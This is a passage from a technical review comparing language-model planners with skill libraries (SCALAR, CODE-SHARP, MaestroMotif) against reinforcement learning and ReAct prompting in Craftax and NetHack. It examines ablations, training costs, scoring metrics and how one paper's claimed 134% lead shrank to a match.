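A second technique reduces the time spent reaching the point where a new skill can be practised. Getting into the dungeon in full Craftax takes about 500 steps, so an agent that starts every episode from the beginning has little time left to practise anything deeper. Zabounidis and colleagues save the state of the game when a skill's preconditions first hold and restart from that checkpoint nine times out of ten. For the deepest skills, this raised the share of training spent on the new skill from almost nothing to over 60%.

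The success rates below are for SCALAR without memory, after a billion training steps. The first two goals are from Craftax-Classic and the last two are from full Craftax.

| Version | Collect diamond | Eat plant | Unlock the way to the Mines | Enter the Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
| No checkpoints | 88.2% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| No checkpoints and no trajectory analysis | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

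Checkpoints made no difference to reaching the diamond, which the agent can do quickly, but they accounted for most of the increase in entry to the Mines. Trajectory analysis alone raised entry from 0% to 1.3%, and adding checkpoints raised it to 9%. Zabounidis and colleagues credit trajectory analysis with the whole increase, but the version that scored 0% also lacked checkpoints. The clearest evidence for trajectory analysis is the plant, where it raised success from 0% to about 90%.

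Restarting too often is also harmful. When the agent returned to a checkpoint 99.9% of the time, its success rate was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in training than in testing, apparently because it had memorized one particular map. Physical robots can't be trained this way, because the state of a real kitchen can't be saved and reloaded.

### Credit across skill boundaries

If training rewards a "collect iron" skill only for collecting iron, the skill isn't optimized to leave the player in a good state for the next skill.

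SCALAR therefore lets rewards from later skills count towards earlier ones. PPO, the learning algorithm, updates a policy according to an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected:

Â_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k,  where δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

V is the network's estimate of future reward, γ is the discount rate, and λ controls how far ahead the sum extends. Both γ and λ are between 0 and 1. If each skill trains in isolation, the sum stops when the skill ends, but in SCALAR it continues into the skills that follow.

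Suppose, for illustration, that collecting iron earns a reward of 1 and making a pickaxe afterwards earns another 1. A player who collects the iron carefully stays healthy and goes on to make the pickaxe 80% of the time, while one who collects it recklessly is badly hurt and makes the pickaxe 20% of the time. Ignoring discounting, both ways of collecting iron are worth 1 if the skill is trained in isolation. If the skill also gets credit for the pickaxe, the careful way is worth 1.8 and the reckless way 1.2, so the skill learns to be careful without anyone having to list good health as a precondition.

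The effect weakens as the later reward gets further away. SCALAR's version without memory uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 50 steps later keeps 61% of its value, but one 500 steps later keeps less than 1%. Checkpoints weaken the effect further, because when an agent restarts past the earlier skills, those skills get no feedback in that episode. Zabounidis and colleagues argue for this form of credit, but their main ablations don't remove it, so it is unclear how much it contributes to SCALAR's success.

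Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, made the opposite choice. They train a higher-level policy along with its skills, with no language model choosing among them, and each skill's value ignores what other skills do later. If a skill stops after K more steps, the estimate of its future reward continues as though the same skill were still running:

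V^ω(s_t) ≈ E[ Σ_{k=0..K} γ^k R_ω(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + γ^{K+1} V̂^ω(s_{t+K+1}) ]

Here ω is the skill, R_ω its own reward and V̂^ω its own current value estimate. Keeping these separate for each skill makes training more stable, because when one skill's value depends on the others, its training target shifts every time they change. Henaff and colleagues trained agents this way on 30 billion frames of NetHack, and they did considerably better than agents without skills, so passing credit across skill boundaries is not essential for good results.

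Training also gives their skills some incentive to leave a good state behind. A fighting skill that ends with low health has a lower expected reward, because it could not keep fighting for long. But saving wood for a crafting skill does not raise the fighting skill's reward. This kind of training therefore suits skills that all depend on the same things, such as staying alive, better than recipes in which one skill uses up what another needs.

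### Letting the library grow

SCALAR trains skills for a supplied goal, while CODE-SHARP has no such goal and keeps adding its own skills. In each round, a language model reads the game's source code, the existing skills and a list of earlier failures, then sketches ten new skills. A second model call turns the sketches into Python programs, and a third selects up to two that seem correct, new and achievable.

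The agent then has to show that it can learn the candidate skills. Bornemann and colleagues train a copy of the agent on the whole library plus the new candidates. A candidate joins the library only if its success rate rises by more than 5 percentage points between the first and last test. This low threshold is meant to keep skills that the agent learns slowly while filtering out lucky successes. The agent failed to learn 7.1% of the skills the judge chose in Craftax-Classic and 18.9% in AI2-THOR, a simulated household.

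The system also revises existing skills. It is more likely to pick a skill that often fails, and it has the model write five variations of it. For example, one skill for killing an orc sent the player into the dungeon before making a stone sword, and a revised version had the player make the sword first. Testing a variation requires no new training, because the network receives only the name of the active skill and the revision changes only when each skill becomes active. The system keeps the best variation if it beats the original.

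In the long experiment on full Craftax, this produced about 20 improved skills per run, in a library of about 90. Success on the revised skills rose from 24.3% to 41.0%. The system keeps whichever version does best in a test, so some of that gain may be luck, but a gain this large is unlikely to be all luck. Most of the successful revisions reordered conditions or added missing prerequisites, so much of what looked like poor control came from errors in the recipe.

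Practice matters here as much as in MaestroMotif. Bornemann and colleagues use three techniques to direct it:

- The game continues after a skill succeeds, and the agent receives a new target from wherever it is.
- Rewards are larger for skills that the agent rarely completes, up to ten times the normal amount.
- If the agent happens to be in a situation that is hard to reach, it is more likely to get a target that makes use of it.

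They removed the three techniques one after another and measured the average score on four long tasks. The average was 50.6 with all three, 31.9 without the third, 21.2 without the second and third, and 13.5 when every episode practised a single target from a fresh start. Single-target episodes also hurt MaestroMotif, so there is now evidence from two games that agents learn skills better when one skill can begin where another ended.

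### Robot skills from human demonstrations

Robot skills mostly come from people. An operator steers a robot through a short task while the system records the camera images and the movements, and someone attaches an instruction such as "pick up the mug". The network learns to reproduce the operator's movements. In its simplest form, training minimises

L = −E[ log π(a | o, l) ]

over recorded images o, instructions l and movements a. Klissarov and colleagues note that SayCan's skills came from large collections of such recordings, combined with rewards that people wrote by hand. A VLA learns all the recorded behaviours in a single network.

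When a skill is trained from demonstrations, the operator has already decided what good behaviour looks like and moved the robot to the right place. Training therefore needs no coded success test to provide a reward and no fast simulator for practice.

Learning skills from recordings takes human labour, and more of it for every behaviour that the existing recordings don't cover. To get a sixth NetHack skill, a designer writes another description and uses more computing. To get a new robot skill, someone may have to operate a robot again. Recordings of separate short tasks also provide no training signal about how one skill affects the next. If operators always grip the mug in a way that makes it hard to hang up, the network will copy that grip.

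### What "zero-shot" leaves out

None of this training counts when a system performs a new task "zero-shot". The main expenses look like this:

| | MaestroMotif | SCALAR | CODE-SHARP | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | About 4 billion steps | 1 billion steps per goal | 2 billion steps | People operating robots |
| Work by the language model | Comparing pairs of situations for each of five skills, and writing code | $2.83 for all experiments | About 100 rounds of proposals and 85 of revisions | None for the skills themselves |
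| What people write | Skill descriptions, start and stop conditions, a training schedule | A vocabulary of facts | General categories for proposals and revisions | An instruction for each recording |
| What else it needs | Recorded play by people and by trained agents | A tutorial, a readable state and, for checkpoints, a way to save the game | Source code or a description of the state | Demonstrations |

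The figure of 4 billion steps for MaestroMotif comes from the training command that Klissarov and colleagues released with their code. It leaves out the steps used to collect the situations that the language model compared. For *Motif*, collecting them meant training ten agents for a billion steps each, or 10 billion steps in total. MaestroMotif's situations came from an agent trained with the *Motif* method and from recorded human games. Anyone can now download the data, but a new game would require new data.

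The comparisons also take computing time. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues estimate in the instructions for the *Motif* code that a 70-billion-parameter model would take 72 GPU-hours on Nvidia V100 processors to judge 100,000 pairs. At that rate, judging 100,000 pairs for each of five skills would take 360 GPU-hours, though newer processors would be faster.

The number of environment steps is a poor measure of computing time. SCALAR's billion steps took about an hour on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, while CODE-SHARP's 2 billion took roughly three days. CODE-SHARP uses a larger type of network than most versions of SCALAR and calls a language model between rounds of training.

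Access to source code is an unusual advantage, but CODE-SHARP still partly works without it. When Bornemann and colleagues withheld the code of Craftax-Classic, average success over the 22 achievements fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. The system never produced working skills for iron tools or diamonds, because the language model relied on Minecraft recipes. In the long experiment on full Craftax, they also kept the player's health above a minimum so that episodes would not end early, a protection that few real environments offer.

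SCALAR is a special case because Zabounidis and colleagues trained its skills for each goal they tested. By the definitions used here, it is a well-organised form of task-specific reinforcement learning. An agent could reuse its skills for other goals that need the same tools, but the results mainly show that dividing a task into skills helps an agent learn that task.

### When a shared library pays off

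A library is expensive at first and cheap afterwards. Let L be the cost of training it, p the cost of planning for each new task, and T the cost of training a separate policy for one task. For N tasks, the library costs L + pN and separate training costs TN. The library is cheaper when

N > L / (T − p)

For an example with real budgets, take the long experiment by Bornemann and colleagues. The library and the task-specific agents each trained for 2 billion steps. A third kind of agent first trained for 2 billion steps on Craftax's ordinary rewards and then for another 100 million on each task. Assume that every task needs its own task-specific agent, that planning uses no environment steps, and that all the methods perform well enough to be useful. The totals, in billions of steps, are then:

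| Number of tasks | Separate policies | Shared training, then fine-tuning | Skill library | Library at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 40 | 4.0 | 2 | 3 |

The library takes as many training steps as separate policies for one task, and fewer for two or more. The last column allows for the copies of the agent that test new skills. Each round has ten units of ordinary training and five of testing, so if the stated 2 billion steps leave out the tests, the actual total would be about 3 billion. The library would still take fewer steps than separate policies from the second task onward.

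The comparison with fine-tuning is much closer. At 2 billion steps the library has a small advantage from the start, but at 3 billion it does not match fine-tuning until the tenth task. Most of the saving comes from sharing the bulk of the training among tasks, which fine-tuning also does. The library adds speed, because a new plan takes minutes at most and needs no reward function for the new task.

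MaestroMotif needs more training steps at the start. If a separate NetHack policy for each task takes 2 billion steps, as in the example command for *Motif*, then a 4-billion-step skill library takes fewer steps in total from the third task onward. If the library also needs 10 billion steps of play to collect data for comparisons, it takes fewer only from the eighth task. The eighth-task figure applies only when the separate policies learn from the game's own rewards, since policies trained with the *Motif* method would need the same data.

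These estimates also assume that the library contains every skill the tasks require. If half the tasks need behaviour it lacks and must be trained separately, the break-even point doubles, and a 4-billion-step library reduces total training only from the fifth task onward.

In a fast simulator, this may matter little. If a billion steps take an hour on one processor, paying someone to describe the skills can easily cost more than training several policies from scratch. On a physical robot that makes ten movements a second, a billion steps would take more than three years, so training a policy this way is impractical even for one task. The useful comparison there is between recording new demonstrations for every task and reusing existing ones.

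## Experiments against task-specific reinforcement learning

The main reason to expect a planner to beat trial and error has to do with exploration. Suppose that a task has ten stages and that an untrained learner gets through each stage by chance 30% of the time. If the only reward comes at the end, the learner's chance of earning it in one attempt is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. On average, it would need about 170,000 attempts to see a single reward. A planner with ten skills that each succeed 90% of the time would finish the same task in 35% of attempts, with no practice on the task at all.

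This calculation treats the stages as independent, but in a game, a player with good health or a convenient map tends to get through several stages in a row. Suppose the chance is 50% per stage in half of all attempts and 10% in the rest. The average is still 30%, but the learner finishes about 490 times in a million, roughly 80 times as often as if the stages were independent. A fast simulator also helps. At 1,000 steps per attempt, a billion steps allow a million attempts, so even the original learner would earn about six rewards. But 30% is high for many stages. Hafner's random agent made a wood pickaxe in only 0.3% of episodes.

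Rewards along the way weaken the argument much more. If every stage gives a reward, the learner receives at least one in 30% of its first attempts and can practise the first stage until it is reliable, then the second, and so on. Once the first nine stages each succeed 90% of the time, the learner completes the tenth in 0.9^9 × 0.3, or about 12%, of attempts. The learner's designer still has to know which stages to reward and how to detect them. A language model can supply that knowledge, but so can a person who writes the rewards, or a game that already has them. The exploration argument is therefore a good reason to divide a long task into stages, but a weaker reason to have a planner choose among skills at test time.

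In the three main experiments, the trained agents could all get some reward before the end of the task. The experiments therefore compare planners with reinforcement learning as people actually practise it, which is a harder test for the planners than the ten-stage calculation.

### Nine tasks in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested MaestroMotif on nine tasks from the early part of NetHack. Three tasks are to reach the Gnomish Mines, Minetown (a town deeper in the Mines) and the Oracle's level. Another three count the player's dealings with shopkeepers and altars. The rest combine several goals:

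- Golden Exit: move between the first three levels until the player has 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit the game.
- Level Up & Sell: stay on the first level until the player reaches experience level 4, then sell an item to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps.
- Discovery Hunger: find the Mines, eat there when hungry, and then reach the Oracle's level.

Three comparison agents were trained separately on each task, which took several GPU-days per task. The first learned from *Motif* rewards generated from the task description. The second received more reward when the game's text matched the task description more closely, as measured by a text encoder. The third learned with PPO from the real task reward plus the game's score. Only the third is task-specific reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the other two learned from rewards derived automatically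 from the task description.

| Task | MaestroMotif | *Motif* | Text similarity | PPO, task reward plus score | Language model choosing each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Items priced by a shopkeeper | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
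| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | no result | 0% |
| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | no result | 0% |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | no result | 0% |

The percentages are success rates and the other figures are average counts. MaestroMotif's results come from nine runs, with three generated programs for each of three separate trainings of the skills. The standard error for reaching the Mines is 1.7 percentage points for MaestroMotif and 2.3 for *Motif*, so chance can't explain the gap. MaestroMotif still failed more than half the time on every task measured by success rate.

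Klissarov and colleagues attribute the trained agents' failures to the difficulty of exploring and assigning credit over such long tasks. That explanation fits the Oracle's level, which the PPO agent never reached, better than it fits the Mines. An agent that reaches the Mines in 3.2% of episodes receives the task reward about once in every 30 games, which should be often enough to learn from. The game's score provides frequent rewards, but it may also have led the agent to stop looking for the second staircase that leads to the Mines. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent can build up a high score by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters.

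The MaestroMotif paper also reports results for agents trained only to maximise the score, including one that imitated an expert player. These agents scored well but rarely did anything the nine tasks asked for. The score is therefore a poor substitute for the tasks, which suggests that the combined reward is a weak form of task-specific training. The paper gives no result for an agent trained on the real task reward in the composite tasks, where MaestroMotif's advantage is most striking.

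MaestroMotif's advantage might also come from the extra information in its prompts, which contain skill descriptions, advice on exploring the dungeon and facts about how the branches connect. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by giving the same information to the language model that judged situations for *Motif*. Success stayed at 9% for the Mines and was 1.7% for the Oracle's level, so the extra knowledge was of little use without separate skills and a program to select them. However, this control does not account for the choice of skills, which closely suited these tasks: the Merchant for the shops, the Worshipper for the altars, and the Descender and Ascender for the journeys.

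Klissarov and colleagues also found that, with the skills held fixed, performance across the tasks improved clearly when larger Llama models wrote the programs. Testing and revising the program helped the 405-billion-parameter model significantly but made no significant difference for the smaller ones, perhaps because they could not find the mistakes in their own code. Current models write much better code than any of these, so a repetition today would probably lose fewer games to faulty programs, but it would still lose games in which the character dies while the Descender skill is taking it down.

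### Four long tasks in full Craftax

The agents trained on each NetHack task started with no previous experience, while MaestroMotif's skills had already been trained at length in the game. The November 2026 version of *CODE-SHARP*, by Bornemann and colleagues, includes a baseline that also had earlier training. This agent learned from the ordinary rewards of full Craftax, which the paper calls Craftax-Extended, before being fine-tuned on each tested task.

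There are four tasks, each with stages that the player must complete in order:

- Navigation has 6 stages. The player goes down through the orcs' dungeon and the Gnomish Mines to the Sewers and finds an enchantment table.
- Crafting has 5 stages, which are pickaxes of wood, stone and iron, followed by an iron sword and iron armour.
- Dungeon has 11 stages. The player gathers supplies, goes down to find a potion and fight, returns to the surface and eats.
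- Mines has 10 stages. The player makes tools and torches, kills eight orcs, enters the Mines, finds food and water there, and looks for a diamond.

The planner's programs for these tasks used CODE-SHARP's existing skills without further training. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for early stages. "Fixed step lists" refers to a version of CODE-SHARP that uses complete lists of prerequisites instead of the recursive rule. The three approximate figures for Crafting are calculated from the averages.

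| Task | Planner with skills | Fine-tuned agent | Task-specific agent | Fixed step lists | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Crafting | 66.5 | about 58 | 5.3 | about 16 | about 11 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 | 38.2 | 31.0 | 8.0 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Average | 50.55 | 47.9 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

On average, the planner scored four times as high as the task-specific agents but only slightly higher than the fine-tuned ones. The planner did better than the fine-tuned agent on Dungeon, where their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (81 to 93 for the planner, 75 to 80 for the fine-tuned agent). The fine-tuned agent did better on Navigation, where the intervals don't overlap either. Its lead on Mines is small enough to be due to chance.

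The planner led for most of the Navigation task but lost to the fine-tuned agent because it was unreliable at one late step. It reached the Gnomish Mines in 59.8% of episodes, against 38.9% for the fine-tuned agent, and killed the eight gnomes there in 12.6%, against 9.7%. But it reached the next floor, the Sewers, in only 0.9% of episodes, against 5.6%. In episodes where the agent had killed the gnomes, the planner's agent went on to reach the Sewers about 7% of the time and the fine-tuned agent about 58%.

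The task-specific agents provide a direct test of the exploration argument. They trained for 2 billion steps and earned a reward for each stage. In Crafting, they made a stone pickaxe in 97.7% of episodes but never an iron one. Bornemann and colleagues also tested, in the first version of their paper (February 2026), an agent with the same kind of network, algorithm and training settings that had learned from Craftax's ordinary rewards instead. It made the iron pickaxe in 45.1% of episodes. Unlike the task-specific agents, it had been rewarded for finding coal, finding iron and placing a furnace, all of which the player needs to do between making the two pickaxes. With these intermediate rewards, reinforcement learning could get from the stone pickaxe to the iron one without a planner.

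The task-specific agents were therefore also weak baselines. In Navigation, they reached the first dungeon in 10.3% of episodes, while the agent with ordinary rewards did so in 84.6%. Anyone training an agent for the task would notice such a failure and add rewards, so a fourfold lead over these agents exaggerates a planner's practical advantage.

The planner's results varied widely between runs. In the February version, which reports the same average for the planner, its Crafting score ranged from 1.7 to 93.3. The worst stone-pickaxe rate was 1.9%, so at least one combination of library and program failed near the beginning. The agents trained on ordinary rewards ranged only from 32.5 to 38.7. Someone who builds a single library might therefore get a system much better or much worse than the average.

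### A high score without finishing

Bornemann and colleagues call their score the geometric mean of the stages' success rates. A true geometric mean is zero if any rate is zero, yet the task-specific agent scored 0.5 on Navigation with five zeros among its six stages. The published figures instead fit the formula that Hafner used for Crafter:

score = exp[ (1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i) ] − 1

N is the number of stages and s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed stage i. Adding 1 to each rate prevents a single zero from making the whole score zero. For the task-specific agent on Navigation, the only non-zero rate is 10.3%, so the score is exp[ln(11.3)/6] − 1 ≈ 0.50.

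Averaging success rates over a task's stages can rank agents differently from how often they finish the task. For example, in a task with four stages, agent A might always complete the first three but complete the fourth in only 5% of episodes, while agent B gets stuck at the start in 60% of episodes and otherwise completes all four. Agent A has the higher average (76% against 40%), but agent B finishes the task more often (40% of episodes against 5%).

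| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Score | Finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 48.9 | 5% |
| Agent B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40.0 | 40% |

Agent A has the higher score, but agent B finishes the task eight times as often. Similarly, in the real results, the task-specific agent scored 38.2 on Dungeon because it nearly always completed the first six stages, but it finished the task in only 0.4% of episodes.

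Because the stages come in a fixed order, the success rate at the last stage is the rate for the whole task:

| Task | Planner with skills | Fine-tuned agent | Task-specific agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Crafting | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Dungeon | 68.0% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Mines | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

By this measure, the planner has a clearer advantage. It finished Crafting almost three times as often as the fine-tuned agent and was also well ahead on Dungeon. Neither agent could reliably complete the two deeper tasks, and the fine-tuned agent's higher score on Mines reflects progress through the middle stages, such as finding water, rather than more diamonds. The partial scores are useful for measuring progress on tasks that almost no agent finishes, but they do not mean that the planner completes half of its tasks.

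### From a 134% lead to a match

In the abstract of the February version of *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann and colleagues claimed that their system outperformed both pretrained agents and task-specific experts by over 134% on average. But in the November version, they claimed only that it matched agents trained on ground-truth rewards, which come with the game.

The planner's scores on the four tasks average 50.55 in both the February and November versions, and the task-specific agents' scores are almost identical too. The change came from the strongest opponent, which in February was the agent trained on Craftax's ordinary rewards. Bornemann and colleagues tested this agent without any training on the four tasks. It scored 6.9 on Navigation, 35.2 on Crafting, 24.4 on Dungeon and 20.0 on Mines, for an average of 21.6. The planner's average is about 134% higher, so the figure describes its lead over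 the pretrained agent. Its lead over the task-specific agents was more than 300%.

The pretrained agent could not be told which task to do, and Bornemann and colleagues wrote in February that this limited its performance. On Navigation, which requires nothing else first, the agent went down to the dungeon in 84.6% of episodes. On Dungeon, the player must first collect several supplies, including a sapling, and the agent did all of this and then went down in only 11.1% of episodes. It could usually find the dungeon, but nothing directed it to collect a sapling first.

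In November, the fine-tuned agent had 100 million steps of training on each task, an extra 5% on its original 2 billion. On Dungeon, it collected the supplies and descended in 79.8% of episodes. The strongest opponent's average score rose from 21.6 to 47.9, and the planner's lead shrank from 134% to about 6%. Most of the original lead had come from telling only the planner what to do.

The budget for the planner's skills and the task-specific agents stayed at 2 billion steps. The metric also stayed the same, although the later version reports confidence intervals instead of the lowest and highest scores. In the February version, only CODE-SHARP's agent found an enchantment table or a diamond in these tasks. That claim also disappeared in the later version, where the new fine-tuned agent found both, and found the table more often than CODE-SHARP's agent did.

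Matching reinforcement learning is still a considerable result for the planner. Its skills were trained without any of Craftax's hand-designed rewards, and it needed neither a reward nor practice for the four tasks. But this result bears on a different question from the one in the February abstract. Someone who can train for a further 100 million steps on each task, and can write a reward for it, has little reason to expect much higher scores from the planner than from reinforcement learning.

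### Diamonds and the Gnomish Mines

SCALAR produced the largest reported gains over standard reinforcement learning in Craftax. It trained its skills towards each tested goal, so these gains were not zero-shot. Zabounidis and colleagues compared it with two learning algorithms, PPO and PQN (which learns how valuable each action is and picks the best), using several kinds of network, including recurrent and transformer networks, which can remember earlier observations. Every agent trained for a billion steps, and the figures are averages over five runs.

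| Agent | Collect diamond | Eat plant | Enter the Mines | Unlock the way to the Mines | Enter dungeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| SCALAR, transformer | 45.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 34.1% | 85.2% |
| PQN, recurrent | 46.9% | 55.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| PQN | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.4% |
| PPO, recurrent | 40.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
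| PPO | 35.4% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 34.5% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 87.4% |
| PPO, transformer | 31.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 96.5% |

The first two columns are from Craftax-Classic and the others from full Craftax. SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative, and entered the Gnomish Mines in 9.1%, while no other agent reached them. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that SCALAR's diamond rate was 2.5 times that of the best PPO agent, but this ratio uses plain PPO, which collected a diamond in 35.4% of episodes. Recurrent PPO did so in 40.9%, which makes the ratio about 2.2.

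SCALAR's advantage depends on the network. With a transformer, it collected diamonds 45.0% of the time, slightly less often than recurrent PQN. It also never ate a plant, and Zabounidis and colleagues could not explain why. In the Mines, the plain version owed most of its success to checkpoints, which the ordinary agents did not have. The transformer version offers the cleanest comparison there because it also trained without checkpoints. Its success rate was 8.2%, against 0.0% for PPO with a transformer.

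The reinforcement learning baselines in this experiment were not task-specific, because they received a reward for every achievement in the game and no information that the test was about diamonds. On Craftax-Classic, they made swords in more than 80% of episodes, while SCALAR hardly ever did, because a sword is not needed for a diamond. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed the recipe for an iron sword to require three pieces of iron, PPO's diamond rate fell from 34.8% to 3.1%, while SCALAR's stayed at 88.1%. PPO's agent probably made swords with the iron it needed for a pickaxe.

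SCALAR was just as fragile when the change affected its own plan. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, SCALAR's diamond rate fell to 5.4%, about the same as PPO's. When a crafting table required one more piece of wood, SCALAR's rate fell to 0.7%, while PPO's was 32.8%. After the language model studied successful attempts under the new rules and corrected the plan, SCALAR's rate returned to about 86% in both cases. An explicit plan is easier to repair than a network, but until someone repairs it, a small error near the beginning can make all the later steps fail.

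Concentrating on one goal also had a drawback. SCALAR's plain version entered the first dungeon in only 58.4% of episodes, far less often than any ordinary agent. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of fighting practice. The ordinary agents earned rewards for killing zombies and skeletons on the surface, and that practice helped them survive underground. SCALAR's plan left those fights out because a player can enter the dungeon without them.

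A fairer test of the planning would reward PPO only for each step toward the diamond, or take an agent with general experience and train it further on diamonds. The fine-tuned agent in *CODE-SHARP* more than doubled its average score with that kind of further training. Such training might close much of SCALAR's lead, though SCALAR's ability to find and correct the list of steps would still be useful when nobody knows the steps in advance.

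Bornemann and colleagues later compared CODE-SHARP with SCALAR on collecting diamonds. CODE-SHARP's agents had 100 million steps of general practice in Craftax-Classic, then trained for another 200 million on the skills that lead to a diamond. They then succeeded 63.2% of the time, against 45% for SCALAR after a billion steps. Both systems used transformers, which is a reasonable way to match them, but SCALAR did worse with a transformer than without one. The version without a transformer succeeded 88.2% of the time, which is still the highest rate.

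### Unequal conditions

Results for standard reinforcement learning can vary a lot between experiments. PPO with a transformer never entered the Gnomish Mines in the tests by Zabounidis and colleagues. In the February version of *CODE-SHARP*, an agent with the same algorithm and kind of network, also trained on Craftax's ordinary rewards, entered them in 21.0% of Navigation episodes. It had trained for 2 billion steps instead of 1 billion, and the minimum health that Bornemann and colleagues enforced in their long experiment may have helped too. The failure under Zabounidis and colleagues' training budget and rules therefore does not show that PPO cannot reach the Mines.

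The minimum health makes *CODE-SHARP*'s results hard to compare with any from the normal game. It could also favour a planner over the trained agents, even if every agent has the same protection. Rewarding each skill for a single outcome gives less incentive for caution, as SCALAR's trouble in the dungeon suggests, and the minimum health hides that weakness. The size of this effect is unknown, but a run under the ordinary rules would show it.

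Training both methods for the same number of steps does not fully ensure a fair comparison. The task-specific agents in *CODE-SHARP* trained for the same 2 billion steps as the skill library, but they also used the same training settings, which may not have suited a task with so few rewards. In NetHack, MaestroMotif's skills may have had about twice as much practice as any one trained agent.

CODE-SHARP's language model reads the environment's source code, which a reinforcement learning agent has no means of using, even when writing the program for a task. Without the code, CODE-SHARP never learned to make iron tools in Craftax-Classic. Three of the five stages in the Crafting task are iron items, so the planner would probably lose its lead there over the fine-tuned agent if it couldn't read the code. The fine-tuned agent has its own advantage because it learns from rewards that Craftax's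 designers wrote by hand. Whether source code or such rewards are easier to obtain depends on the environment. Outside simulators, source code and ready-made lists of achievements are both usually unavailable.

The choice of tasks affects the comparison most in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues based their tasks on landmarks from a players' guide and earlier research, but they also chose the five skills, and every task can be completed by combining those skills. A task that required throwing daggers or casting spells might have reversed the result. Zabounidis and colleagues had less freedom to choose tasks because their goals are achievements that already existed in Craftax, although they reported mainly the hardest ones, where a long chain of prerequisites favours SCALAR. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann and colleagues designed the four tasks themselves, but a language model had produced the skills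 without targeting those tasks. CODE-SHARP's narrow result against the fine-tuned agent is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than MaestroMotif's much larger lead in NetHack.

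## Experiments against ReAct-style prompting

A language model can also attempt a new task with no training and no skill library. It reads the task, a list of actions and a description of the scene, and chooses what to do. To compare planners with this approach, researchers usually use ReAct, a prompting method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022).

An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. ReAct enlarges the set to

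Â = A ∪ L

where L contains any text the model could write. A text from L is called a thought. It changes nothing in the environment, but it becomes part of the context, the running record of what the model has observed, thought and done, so it can influence later choices. An action from A does change the environment, and the model reads the result before it chooses again.

In this invented example from Crafter, the player has a wooden pickaxe and one piece of wood, stands between a table and a rock, and wants a stone pickaxe.

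| Model call | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a stone, and there is a rock to the right. | Move right | The rock is directly ahead |
| 2 | | Collect | 1 stone in the inventory |
| 3 | I can only craft beside the table, which is to the left. | Move left | The table is two squares away |
| 4 | | Move left | The table is next to the player |
| 5 | | Make stone pickaxe | A stone pickaxe in the inventory |

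Some calls have no thought because, in tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write one.

ReAct calls the model once per key press, so five key presses take five calls. A planner with one skill for mining stone and another for making the pickaxe would need two calls, and a program like MaestroMotif's would need none during play. Reaching the dungeon in full Craftax takes about 500 steps, so ReAct would need about 500 calls.

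The reading adds up even faster than the calls. Suppose that each call adds m tokens (word fragments) to the context and that the model rereads all of it every time. After N calls, it has read about

m(1 + 2 + … + N) ≈ mN²/2

tokens. With m = 100, a game of 5,000 key presses would require 1.25 billion tokens, while 500 choices of skills would require 12.5 million. In practice, designers drop old observations from the context, which makes the cost roughly proportional to N. The model may then forget a staircase it passed a hundred steps earlier.

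### Two differences in one comparison

In the NetHack and Craftax experiments, the prompted models did far worse than the planners. For example, a model that chose every action reached the Gnomish Mines in 0.1% of NetHack games, against 46% for MaestroMotif. But the two systems differ in both the size of their actions and the time at which the model makes its choices:

| | Model chooses after each result | Model writes its choices in advance |
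|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | ReAct in the NetHack and Craftax experiments | A complete list of key presses |
| Skills | SayCan | MaestroMotif and CODE-SHARP |

The published comparisons are between the top left and the bottom right of this table. Because both skills and planning differ between the two, the comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from having skills and how much from planning ahead.

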